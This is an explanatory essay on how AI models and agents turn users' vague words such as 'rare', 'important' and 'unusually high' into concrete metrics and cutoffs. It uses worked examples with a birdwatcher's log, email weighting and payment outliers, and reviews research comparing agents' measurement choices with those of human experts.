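# How AI models turn a user's vague everyday words into measurable definitions

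## What happens when a request contains a vague word

When people ask AI assistants for programs, analyses or decisions, they often use words such as *rare*, *important*, *unusual* and *recent* without an exact measure in mind. A program cannot run on such words, so the assistant has to replace each one with a rule that a computer can apply. That rule then determines which birds, emails or payments the user sees.

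These assistants run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of AI measurement in economics, describes how such a network learns from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts the numbers until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. A language model responds to a request with text, which can be computer code. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run the code, open files, read error messages and try again until the job is done.

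Suppose a birdwatcher keeps a log with one row per sighting: the date, the species, the place. She tells an agent, "Build me a page that highlights the rare birds in my sightings log." Somewhere in the code that comes back there may be a passage like this:

```
total = number of sightings in the log
for each species in the log:
    share = sightings of that species / total
    if share < 0.01:
        highlight(species)
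```

The page loads and shows some of the birds in yellow, but it contains three decisions that the birdwatcher did not make. The quantity is the number of log entries for a species, so a flock of two hundred starlings that she entered once counts as one. The comparison group, the set of things the program compares a species with, is everything in this log, though it could have been all the birds of the region. The cutoff, the value at which the word starts to apply, is one percent, so in a log of 1,200 sightings, a species with 11 entries turns yellow and a species with 12 does not. The loop cannot run without a cutoff, but other equally defensible rules would highlight other species.

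### Construct, operationalization and metric

Social scientists have long had to make this kind of replacement, with words like *trust* and *intelligence*, and they have names for its parts. The construct is the concept someone wants to measure, here rarity. Operationalization means replacing the construct with a definite procedure that yields a number or a yes/no answer. The metric is the finished rule, which specifies a quantity, a comparison group and, where needed, a cutoff.

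Even seemingly obvious terms like "height" and "monthly income" need definitions before they can be measured. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with a person's height, which depends on whether hair and shoes count. For someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. The paper also retells a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system, which calculated each claimant's monthly income by adding up wages over a rolling month that began when the person filed the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the system calculated the benefit from that figure.

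Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who build computer systems tend to treat the construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and so can't notice when the two differ. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, follows the social scientists Adcock and Collier in distinguishing four stages: the background concept (everything people associate with the word), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instrument that does the measuring, and the measurements. The bird page has a background concept, an instrument (the loop) and measurements (the yellow rows). Nobody wrote the explicit definition, so the birdwatcher can check the loop only against her own sense of the word.

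### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified

People call a request "vague" when it has any of three problems, each of which needs its own treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes them with examples. *Bat* is ambiguous because it has two meanings, the animal and the club. *Bald* has one meaning but is vague, because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. "I ordered filet mignon" is underspecified because it leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A waiter who brought it raw wouldn't contradict the order but would annoy the customer, while raw meat from a butcher would be normal.

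A word can have more than one of these problems. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of *harmful*, which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even if it is taken to mean emotional harm, it remains unclear which cases are bad enough to count.

The birdwatcher's request is ambiguous, vague and underspecified. *Rare* is ambiguous because it can mean that few of the birds exist or that they seldom turn up here. An endangered species that visits her garden every week is rare only in the first sense, while a common species that a storm has blown far off its route is rare only in the second. Even if she means the second, the word is still vague, and the sorites paradox applies to it. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) illustrates the paradox with *tall*. If a ten-foot person is tall, and a thousandth of an inch less can make no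 difference, then by small steps a one-inch person is tall too. Similarly, if a species with 11 entries in her log is rare, then surely one with 12 is too, and so on up to the house sparrow. The request is also underspecified because, if she moved house two years ago, her log covers two places, and her sentence leaves open whether sightings from the old one count.

Interpreting an ambiguous word means choosing among a few meanings, and the speaker usually knows which one she meant. A vague word instead requires a cutoff somewhere on a scale, which she may never have set. Hearst, Tory and Setlur make the same distinction in *Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces*, which covers software that answers questions with charts. They separate deciding how far an item matches *expensive* from deciding which of two things a user meant by a question. They add that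 earlier systems of this kind had addressed ambiguity but not vagueness.

### Why people ask this way

The birdwatcher could have asked for species that made up less than one percent of her entries, but people seldom talk like that. Hearst and colleagues list four reasons, taken from a 2010 book by the linguist Kees van Deemter: vague speech saves effort, it avoids error, the speaker and listener may not share a metric, and precision may not matter.

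*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of how vague words can be more useful than precise ones. In the first, a runner who tells a friend "I can run the steeplechase very fast" conveys more than one who gives a time of 11 minutes 12 seconds, if the friend has no idea what a good steeplechase time is. In the second, a party guest is certain that between 40 and 100 people came and thinks 70 is the most likely number. Saying "between 40 and 100" is safe but nearly useless, while "between 60 and 80" is false if 85 people came. If the guest says "around 70", the statement isn't false even if 85 came, and the listener also learns the guest's best guess.

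Lipman's example of vague contracts is closer to the birdwatcher's request, because both give instructions rather than report facts. He suggests that contracts often demand "appropriate care" instead of listing duties because the parties fear that exact wording would trap them in circumstances they cannot yet imagine. The word *rare* protects the birdwatcher in the same way. If she had said "fewer than five sightings", she would have excluded the bird she cares about most, which she has seen six times in twenty years.

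Researchers still disagree about whether these reasons explain vagueness. Lipman models a speaker and a listener who want the same outcome, and proves that if any language achieves the best possible result, one with sharp boundaries does too. In his example, a speaker has only two words for describing a stranger's height to someone who will look for him at an airport, and the best use of those words puts a sharp line at the median height. In *What Game Theory can do for NLG*, van Deemter (2009) similarly doubts that saving effort explains vagueness. A doctor who wants to spare a patient the decimals can round the temperature to a whole degree, which is short and has a sharp meaning, so brevity alone does not explain why the doctor would say "a high fever". In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, van Deemter suggests another explanation, that vague words can help people look for things when different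 speakers draw the line in slightly different places. Experiments have not settled the matter. Green and van Deemter (2019) report in *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness* that the benefits for hearers and readers are hard to establish.

None of them concludes that people should stop using vague words. Lipman takes it as obvious that vague language is useful and faults his models for not explaining why. His best guess is that people's view of the world is itself vague, rather than precise but loosely described. If he is right, the birdwatcher may have had no number in mind for the assistant to recover. The one percent is information the assistant added, and her request was not faulty for lacking it.

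Requests about data often contain vague words. Hearst and colleagues counted the vague modifiers in 578 questions that 75 people wrote after seeing descriptions of five datasets. *Most* appeared 117 times and *highest* 32 times, but *high* and *expensive* appeared only three times each. Superlatives were much more common, and they don't require a cutoff the way *high* does, but they can still leave unclear which quantity to measure. One participant asked which destination "has the most shipping problems". The destination that receives the most parcels may well have the most problems in total but rank far lower by problems per parcel.

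### What is new when a model does the converting

Officials, judges and analysts have always decided what vague words mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues identify three things that change when a language model does this. Many people put their questions to the same few systems, so one way of interpreting a word spreads widely. People also tend to treat a model's output as final, whereas they might discuss a colleague's. And a model's definition lacks the procedure and named author that others can usually challenge when an institution defines a term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that models often must pick one meaning to be useful, and that many such choices are harmless.

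A colleague to whom the birdwatcher described her page would probably have come back with questions, if only because building it would take a week, whereas an agent delivers the finished page at once. *Software as Content* (2026) describes vibe coding, a term Andrej Karpathy coined in early 2025, in which the user says what she wants, accepts the code without reading it closely, and pastes any errors back in. It works for people who cannot program. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) recounts how a school employee built an app for managing school trips this way, entirely in Romanian, though the tool made significant mistakes. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, videos and similar sources, found that people without software experience produced usable apps quickly, often with no testing and a good deal of uncritical trust.

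Experienced programmers are more careful. Those observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) planned their features and reviewed the output meticulously. But a reviewer can't confirm that `share < 0.01` is right without knowing what the birdwatcher wanted, which the code doesn't show.

Looking at the result does not help much either. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that apps with a visual interface suit vibe coding because users can easily judge what appears on the screen. They can judge the layout and the shade of yellow this way. But a rare bird that the app fails to highlight is displayed the same way as a common one, so users can't see the cutoff unless the assistant mentions it, which it often does not.

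Users also can't count on a model to turn words into numbers as they would. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The instruction said that architects should spend more time on innovation, with one of ten words before "more", and the model had to answer with a share of working time. At the most repeatable setting, with thirty runs per word, the ten words produced only five different typical answers. *Slightly*, *marginally*, *somewhat* and *mildly* all produced 50 percent, while *moderately* produced 45, which is less than *slightly*. When the instruction asked for an increase from a current share of 75 percent, all ten words produced 80, although a user who picks *considerably* over *slightly* expects the choice to make a difference. The study covers one model on one artificial task, and Tabach has not yet checked his ranking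 of the words against human judgments.

### Writing a formula or judging each item

The loop in the bird page is one of two ways to get from a word to a result. The model writes a formula once, and the computer applies it to every row without the model's help. The other way is for the model to read and judge each item itself. Dell and Rambachan note that a researcher who has defined "economic policy uncertainty" can find it in newspapers either way, with a keyword search or by prompting a language model on each article.

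*PLOP* (2026), a paper on database queries, gives the item-by-item route an exact form, which it calls a semantic filter. Take a table *R*, a condition φ in plain English and a model *M*. The filter keeps

{ *r* ∈ *R* : *M*(*r*, φ) = true },

that is, every row *r* for which the model answers yes to the condition. It needs one call to the model per row.

In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) worked with profiles of 4,500 company founders. Having a model judge every profile means asking it a question such as "did this founder scale a company past 200 employees?" 4,500 times, and its answer about the same person may change from one run to the next. The profiles already had fields for job titles and company sizes, so the researchers had the model write the rule as code instead. Code gives the same answer every time, and a person can open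 it and change the 200-employee threshold.

Free text is harder to grade with a formula. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading how *relevant* documents are to a search query. In the first, a model wrote three short programs for each query to grade the documents, and the researchers averaged the grades. In the second, another model read the documents and graded them. The researchers scored both methods on their agreement with human assessors, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two methods scored about the same on three collections of short web passages, but on research articles about COVID-19 the programs scored 0.51 and the reading model 0.68. Writing the programs cost between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, so they were cheaper than having a model read the documents once a query had more than about 200 to 350 documents.

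For the query "what is cold bridging", all three programs searched for phrases like "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", so they gave the lowest grade to a passage that explained the idea in other words. The reading model graded that passage correctly. However, the programs' definitions are visible in their code. One program counted an article as being about whale watching in California only if it named Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere. That "half" is as arbitrary as the birdwatcher's one percent, but anyone who opens the program can find it and argue with it. (Agichtein and colleagues did not test how well people can read and check such programs.) When a model judges each item, people can't find the cutoff in this way because it is somewhere in the model's billions of numbers.

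For the bird log, choosing between a formula and a semantic filter also changes what "rare" means, even though the request is the same. The formula counts entries across the whole log, so it measures rarity among the birdwatcher's own sightings. A semantic filter gives the model a single row to judge, such as a dunlin at the reservoir on 12 May. The row does not show how often dunlins appear in the log, so the model can only rely on what it has learned about dunlins in general from people's writing about the species.

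## Choosing the quantity that stands for the word

Before an assistant can set a cutoff for *rare*, it has to pick something to count. The loop in the bird page counted log entries, but a careful log contains other things to count. Suppose the birdwatcher has been on 120 outings and recorded which species she saw each time and how many birds of each. Suppose the assistant can also look up regional checklists, which are species lists submitted by other local birdwatchers, and the UK Red List, which names the birds of greatest conservation concern. The figures below are invented, and the last column is an assumption because reviewers revise the real list from time to time.

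| Species | Outings with a sighting (of 120) | Individuals counted | Share of regional checklists | On the UK Red List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sparrow | 96 | 1,400 | 70% | yes |
| Kingfisher | 6 | 6 | 12% | no |
| Waxwing | 1 | 40 | 1% | no |
| Barn owl | 3 | 3 | 4% | no |
| Pheasant | 2 | 3 | 35% | no |

Four rules that a programmer could defend produce four different lists:

| Rule for *rare* | Birds highlighted |
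|---|---|
| At most 5 individuals in the log | Barn owl, pheasant |
| Seen on under 5% of outings | Waxwing, barn owl, pheasant |
| On under 5% of regional checklists | Waxwing, barn owl |
| On the UK Red List | House sparrow |

No species appears on all four lists. The waxwings came as a single flock of 40, so they are more common than kingfishers if the program counts birds, but the rarest species in the log if it counts outings. The pheasant is on two of the lists only because the birdwatcher seldom sees one, perhaps because she avoids farmland. Other people in the region report pheasants on a third of checklists. The Red List rule highlights only the house sparrow, which is the most common bird by every count in the table.

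Three of these rules suit a purpose she might have. The share of outings identifies birds she rarely sees, the regional checklists identify sightings that would interest her neighbours, and the Red List identifies species at risk of extinction. It is harder to think of a purpose for the count of individuals, but a programmer can calculate it by adding up one column.

### Words with one scale and words with several

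*Rare* is fairly simple in one respect, because three of the four rules measure how seldom a bird turns up. Setlur and Kumar (2020) divide adjectives into two groups in *Sentifiers*, which describes a prototype from the software company Tableau that answers typed questions with charts. Words like *large* and *cheap* go with one numerical quantity, size or cost, while words like *good* and *healthy* leave open which feature to measure. *Healthy*, for instance, could depend on a person's weight, exercise and hospital visits.

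Even a word that describes a single scale can match more than one column of data. An *expensive* printer may have a high purchase price or a high total cost including a year's ink. If a word covers several dimensions, someone also has to decide how much each one counts.

Take a request to flag the *important* emails. An assistant might score each email on two attributes, both running from 0 to 1. Let *r* be the share of the sender's past emails that the user answered, and let *d* be the urgency of any deadline in the text. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

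importance = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *d*

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the sender matters relative to the deadline. The scores for three invented emails are as follows:

| Email | *r* | *d* | Score at *w* = 0.7 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's holiday news | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Colleague's request for this week | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
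| Final notice from the tax office | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Few people have considered what value of *w* they would choose, but the choice changes the ranking. At *w* = 0.7 the sister comes first and the tax office last. At *w* = 0.3 the order is reversed. The colleague comes first whenever *w* is between about 0.44 and 0.67, a range that includes the equal weights a programmer might choose to seem neutral.

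Adding the two scores favors an email that does fairly well on both attributes, but a user might feel that one strong reason is enough. If the program takes the higher score instead, the tax notice gets 1, the sister's email 0.9 and the colleague's 0.6, so the colleague's email, which won under equal weights, comes last. The units also matter, because measuring the deadline in hours without changing the weights would make the deadline count far more than the sender.

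People who build predictive models regularly face this problem. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turned fuzzy concepts into a target variable, the column that a model learns to predict. One wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students. This data scientist reasoned that admission tests show what students know, so students whose school grades were lower than their test scores predicted were probably not working hard. The data scientist used that gap as the measure. Students it rated as having a poor work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and its predictions were also consistent with which students stayed on and graduated.

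Another data scientist built a model that combined several signs of student "engagement". When it showed no gain from a new product feature, engineers and product managers asked what it was measuring. The data scientist thought the combined measure was more valid but used a single outcome instead, because colleagues accepted that as hard data. A user could likewise question a weighted sum for *important* if her sister's email dropped to third place.

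### How software finds a column for a word

In the simplest case, the program looks for a column whose name matches the word in the request or is closely related to it. This works for *expensive* when the table has a "price" column, but not for *rare* in the bird log, which has no column for rarity.

Setlur and Kumar tried to bridge that gap for words like *struggling* and *safe*, in the years before chatbots, with statistics about which words people use together. Their program first finds the vague word in the question with a part-of-speech tagger, software that labels each word as a noun, an adjective and so on. It then compares that word with the name of every numerical column, using a large collection of short phrases that Google has counted. The comparison is a score called pointwise mutual information:

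PMI(*m*, *a*) = log [ *p*(*m*, *a*) / ( *p*(*m*) × *p*(*a*) ) ]

In this formula, *p*(*m*) is how often the vague word appears, *p*(*a*) is how often the column's name appears, and *p*(*m*, *a*) is how often they appear together. Suppose *struggling* has a frequency of one in 10,000 and *income* one in 1,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together once in ten million cases. If they actually appear together once in a million, the ratio is 10, and its positive logarithm indicates that they appear together more often than chance would predict. The program keeps the columns whose names appear with the vague word and ranks them from highest score to lowest.

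The score links *struggling* to income but doesn't reveal whether struggling countries have high or low incomes. For the direction, the program uses sentiment analysis, which rates words as positive, negative or neutral in tone. If the word and the column name have the same tone, the program selects high values, and if their tones differ, it selects low ones. *Struggling* is negative and *income* positive, so it shows countries with low incomes. *Unsafe* and earthquake *magnitude* are both negative, so it shows strong earthquakes. (Where no outside standard such as the Richter scale supplies a cutoff, it works one out from the spread of the data.)

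Tone is a crude guide to direction. The program treats neutral words as positive, so if it rated both *rare* and a column called "sightings" as neutral, their tones would match and it would highlight the birds with the most sightings. Setlur and Kumar designed the method for words like *good* rather than *rare*, but the example shows how little of a word's meaning the two statistics capture.

Ten volunteers tried the program on earthquake data or on figures for the health and wealth of nations. They generally liked it, in part because it displayed its interpretation above the chart and let them change it. Of their changes, 69 percent adjusted a range of values and 31 percent added or removed a column, so they often disagreed with the program about what to measure as well as which values to include. One volunteer asked for *affordable* countries and got a range of incomes, but had expected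 something that took account of inflation. Another asked for good places to live and got countries with a high income per person, which to this volunteer raised the issues of gentrification and economic segregation. The program could hardly have avoided these mismatches, because it could only choose among the numerical columns in the table.

A language model has much richer associations and can build a measure that no column contains. It may suggest dividing one column by another or fetching a regional checklist. Even so, it usually starts from the data it has been given, which influence what it measures.

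### The pull towards what is easy to compute

Human analysts also tend to fit their definitions to the data they have. Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the concept first and then collecting data to match, but Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists mostly start with data that somebody collected for another purpose. The researchers describe this as *bricolage*, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is at hand. They build on an earlier study by Passi and Barocas, who followed a corporate data science team for eighteen months and found that it kept redefining its prediction task as it learned which data were available and which outcomes it could predict.

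One of the fifteen interviewees wanted to predict the health complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was so closely related to the blood measurements already in the data that the new model's success might have meant very little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for a clinic.

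Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees were more willing to compromise on meaning than on predictive accuracy when the two conflicted. The paper suggests this is because accuracy can be given as a single number, while no such number exists for how well a column captures "health complications". One data scientist used a fixed pass mark of 0.7 on a common accuracy scale when deciding whether to go on with a project. The same thing can happen with the bird page, where an agent can test whether its code runs but not whether a count of individuals is what she means by *rare*.

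Some interviewees made the effort to resist this pull. One, who was defining animal diseases from veterinary records, went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision with vets. Each round involved checking which animals the current definition misclassified and adding a rule to correct the error. A user who accepts the first version of an app skips this process.

For convenience, an AI agent may also measure different quantities depending on the user's choice of programming language, which the user might regard as a technical detail. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an agent estimate average effects from survey data. When the agent worked in R, a language for statistics, it reported effects on individuals in every run. In Python, it reported effects for the population as a whole. Nesta judged neither choice wrong, but attributed the difference to each language's most popular code libraries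 rather than to the research question.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) provides the best evidence on how current models handle a data column that doesn't measure what its name suggests. One of its three tasks concerns a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which calls about a child to investigate. To decide well, they need to know how likely the child is to come to harm if nobody steps in. The records contain a column that seems to measure this, showing whether someone reported the child again within six months. But some children were investigated and received services, which may be why nobody reported them again. A model that learns from the whole column can therefore rate a child as low-risk because help worked for similar children in the past.

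In Zhang and Coston's notation, *X* is what the staff know about the child, *Y* is the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) is the outcome if nobody intervenes. The staff need the first of these quantities, and the column on its own yields the second:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*]  and  E[*Y* | *X*]

E stands for the average among children with the same known features. One remedy is to learn only from the children whom staff did not investigate. This works only if the known features account for any difference in risk between those children and the rest, and if every kind of child appears in the uninvestigated group.

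Zhang and Coston gave this task and two similar ones, about healthcare costs and job training, to eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the request named the outcome but did not explain the issue, none of the six older models' usable answers handled the issue correctly for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, handled it correctly in 34 of 150 child-welfare answers, 3 of 150 healthcare answers and 117 of 150 job-training answers. Zhang and Coston suspect the job-training results were better because economists have discussed those data so often that the issue appeared in the models' training data. If so, a model's choice of quantity depends partly on how much has been written about the problem.

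The newer models had the skill, however. They wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 answers when the request explained in ordinary language how an intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, even though it still did not name the quantity to estimate. This is encouraging for the birdwatcher, who could say what the page is for even if she couldn't name a measure. The result comes from tasks with a known remedy, though, and two of the three used synthetic records. Zhang and Coston point out that their remedy does not fix another problem in the healthcare task, which is that cost is only a proxy for how much care a patient needs. They mention a widely deployed algorithm that relied on this proxy. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom it gave the same risk score.

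### How agents' choices compare with experts'

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a set of test problems for AI data analysts, was an early attempt to compare the choices of AI and human analysts systematically. It took twelve datasets and research questions from published papers and textbooks. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Eleven trained analysts worked on the questions independently, then judged one another's decisions and others that GPT-4 had suggested. The decisions they accepted became the answer key, which allowed for several defensible approaches to each question.

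BLADE separates choosing a concept from deciding how to measure it. An analyst studying red cards might decide that a player's physical presence could influence the referee. The data have no column for physical presence, but the analyst can calculate body mass index from height and weight. Models from 2024 did poorly at this second step. Gu and colleagues measured precision, the share of a model's analysis that matched the answer key, and coverage, the share of the key that the model found over ten attempts. When turning concepts into columns, every model scored below 60 percent on precision and below 27 percent on coverage.

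The same models were much better at recognizing a good measure than at producing one. The best general-purpose models did well on multiple-choice questions about which calculation best fitted a concept. When they wrote their own analyses, they often skipped the step that transforms the data and used the columns unchanged, particularly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One coding model used a column that did not exist. Models that could run code and look at the data before deciding covered more of the experts' choices, though still far from all of them. Low precision does not prove that the rest of a model's choices were bad, because an answer key drawn from eleven people cannot include every reasonable choice. But when the experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions, they unanimously approved fewer than a third.

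These models are long out of date, and later agents can do more than basic analyses. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with the same data. Both *immigration* and *support* need a measure. *Immigration* can mean the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. *Support* can mean agreement with any one of six survey questions, on subjects such as jobs, housing and health, or a score on a combined scale.

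Claude Code and Codex each did the study twenty times. All forty plans covered at least twelve combinations of measures, which only 40 percent of a sample of human teams did. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the researchers'.

The agents' choices still differed from people's in recognizable ways. Claude Code's main analysis included both the number of resident immigrants and the number of arrivals in the same model, which none of the 342 human models in the sample did. Both agents' results also differed from the human results in the same direction on the combined scale of support, the only measure that required merging several dimensions. Alizadeh and colleagues think the agents probably built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions, whereas the human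 teams combined questions in various ways according to their theories. That would fit the problem with *important*, since the agents differed most consistently from people when they had to decide what to include in the sum.

Other recent experiments make it hard to say simply how good agents have become at this. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave four newer agents better modelling tools, which raised their scores on BLADE by 8 to 73 percent. Those scores measure correctness, completeness and clarity, so they don't show how often an agent picked the same variables as the experts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 Claude Code agents used the same ten years of stock-market records to test six hypotheses, including one about market *efficiency*. Their estimates for efficiency varied with the choices they made during the analysis.

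The breadth that Alizadeh and colleagues found is also less useful to the birdwatcher than to a researcher. A researcher can try twelve combinations of measures and report them all. Her page highlights birds by one rule, so even an agent that could think of all four has to choose one. A user with more expertise might not overrule that choice. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomly assigned each agent an outcome measure to favour. Of the expert analysts working with the agents, 92 percent chose the measure their agent had been assigned.

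## Choosing the comparison group and the cutoff

Once an assistant has chosen a quantity, it still has to decide how much of that quantity is enough. Linguists usually analyse words like *tall* with a formula that leaves this number open. In the version that Égré and Spector (2024) use in *Explaining vague language*,

"*x* is tall" is true if and only if height(*x*) ≥ *t*.

Here *t* is the cutoff. "Gloria is taller than 185 cm" works the same way, except that the sentence gives the number. For *rare*, the inequality is reversed, so a bird is rare if its frequency is at or below *t*.

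The value of *t* depends on the comparison group. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, give the example of Phobos, a big moon of Mars but a small celestial body. Even young children adjust to the comparison group. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine made-up objects called "pimwits", from one to nine inches high, and asked for the tall ones and the short ones. When the researchers added four taller or four shorter pimwits, the children's choices shifted.

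People also use comparison groups that they cannot see. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) point out in *VAQUUM* that nobody would remark on twenty people at a conference, but twenty toddlers there might count as *many*. People compare the twenty toddlers with the number they would expect at a conference, which is not in any list of attendees.

Choosing a comparison group does not determine the cutoff. Égré and Spector contrast *tall* with *I*, which also depends on context. Once a listener knows who is speaking, the meaning of *I* is fixed, but two people who agree to compare Gloria with other adult women can still disagree about whether she is tall. Most linguists accept such a cutoff and leave open how context sets it, according to the online tutorial *Fixing free parameters*, but a programmer has to specify how.

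### Ten payments and five cutoffs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to flag the "unusually high" payments in this list, in pounds:

100, 90, 80, 30, 25, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8

Most rules for this job start with a typical value and a measure of spread. The payments add up to 390, so the mean is 39. To get the standard deviation, the program squares each payment's distance from the mean (the squares total 11,748), averages the squares (1,174.8) and takes the square root (34.3).

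The median, halfway between the two middle payments, is 22.5. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The distances from the median, in order, are 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 10.5, 12.5, 14.5, 57.5, 67.5 and 77.5, and the middle of that list is 11.5. A modified z-score combines the two:

modified z = 0.6745 × (*x* − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The £100 payment scores 4.55, the £90 payment 3.96 and the £80 payment 3.37. Programmers often use 3.5 as the cutoff.

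| Rule for *unusually high* | Cutoff | Payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above the mean | £107.55 | none |
| Top 10 percent | the highest payment | 100 |
| Modified z-score above 3.5 | £82.17 | 100, 90 |
| More than one standard deviation above the mean | £73.28 | 100, 90, 80 |
| Above the median | £22.50 | 100, 90, 80, 30, 25 |

The two-standard-deviation rule suits data that follow a bell curve, where it flags about one value in forty, but these payments don't follow one. The three large payments raise the mean and standard deviation so much that the cutoff is above all three. If the program calculated the cutoff from the other seven payments alone, the cutoff would be about £32, and all three large payments would easily exceed it. A rule that flags values more than three standard deviations above the mean could never flag anything in a list of ten. Even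 if nine payments were zero and the tenth were a million pounds, the tenth would be exactly three standard deviations above the mean.

The top-10-percent rule always flags one payment in ten as unusual, even if all ten are between £10 and £11. The median rule flags half of any list without ties, which may be a fair definition of *high* but hardly of *unusually high*.

The modified z-score assumes that most payments are ordinary and that the ordinary ones differ from one another. If more than half were identical, the MAD would be zero, and the program would have to divide by it. A few extreme values barely affect this method. If someone mistypes £100 as £1,000, the median and the MAD stay the same, so the rule still flags that payment and the £90 one. Under the one-standard-deviation rule, the same error raises the cutoff to about £421, so the rule no longer flags the £90 and £80 payments.

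The comparison group also affects which payments count as unusual. Suppose the three large payments are energy bills and the other seven are lunches. It would be reasonable to apply the one-standard-deviation rule to each group separately. The bills have a mean of £90 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so only the £100 bill is above the cutoff of £98.20. The lunches have a mean of £17.14 and a standard deviation of 7.6, so the cutoff is about £24.70 and the rule flags the lunches at £30 and £25. Splitting the list makes the £90 and £80 payments ordinary and these two lunches unusual, the reverse of the result for the full list.

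The result also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated, which few users would think to ask about. The calculation above divides the sum of squared differences from the mean by the number of payments, as the Python library NumPy does by default. Pandas, another popular library, divides by one less than that number, which statisticians prefer when the data are a sample from a larger population. With pandas, the standard deviation of the bills is exactly 10, so the £100 bill is level with the cutoff rather than above it. The cutoff for lunches rises to about £25.30, leaving only the £30 lunch on the list.

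### Where people put the cutoff

Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009), in *How Tall Is Tall?*, tested rules of this kind against human judgment. They showed each of 181 adults one set of rectangles of different heights, again called pimwits, in shuffled order and asked which were tall. They then compared the answers with eight ways of computing a cutoff, including a fixed height, a fixed number of items, a fixed percentage of items, a number of standard deviations above the mean, and a fixed share of the range from shortest to tallest. They blurred most of the cutoffs slightly, so that a rule could give an item near the cutoff a 60 percent chance of being tall.

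They also tested a different type of rule, a cluster model that sorts the items into groups of similar height and counts an item as tall if it belongs to the tallest group. The model uses many possible groupings and weights each by how well it fits the heights.

Each rule's error was the average gap between the share of people who called an item tall and the probability the rule assigned to that label. The standard-deviation rule had the smallest error, 0.094, followed closely by the range rule and the cluster model at 0.098. The percentage rule had an error of 0.124. It labelled far too many items tall in some sets and far too few in others, so no single percentage could have worked for every set. The fixed-height rule did worst, at 0.283.

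To distinguish between the three leading models, Schmidt and colleagues gave another 107 adults six sets of items designed to make the standard-deviation rule fail. The best version of that rule put the cutoff 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and many items in these sets were above it. Under the rule, all of those items were certainly tall, but participants were unsure about the ones of middling height. Raising the cutoff improved the fit to the new sets but worsened the fit to the old ones. The range rule and the cluster model did well on both, and the data did not show which was better.

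Pezzelle and Fernández write the range rule as a formula for a group *C*:

*T*(*C*) = Max − *k* × (Max − Min), with *k* = 0.29

An item is tall if its height is in the top 29 percent of the range. For the ten payments, the cutoff is 100 − 0.29 × 92, or about £73, which flags the top three. Any cutoff between £30 and £80 would flag the same three because no payment lies in that gap. The cluster model would probably put its cutoff there too.

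These experiments don't make the range rule a good default for software. Participants judged which shapes were *tall*, but *unusually high* may need a stricter cutoff than *high*. The sets of shapes also contained no errors. The range rule depends entirely on the largest and smallest values, so the mistyped £1,000 would move its cutoff to about £712.

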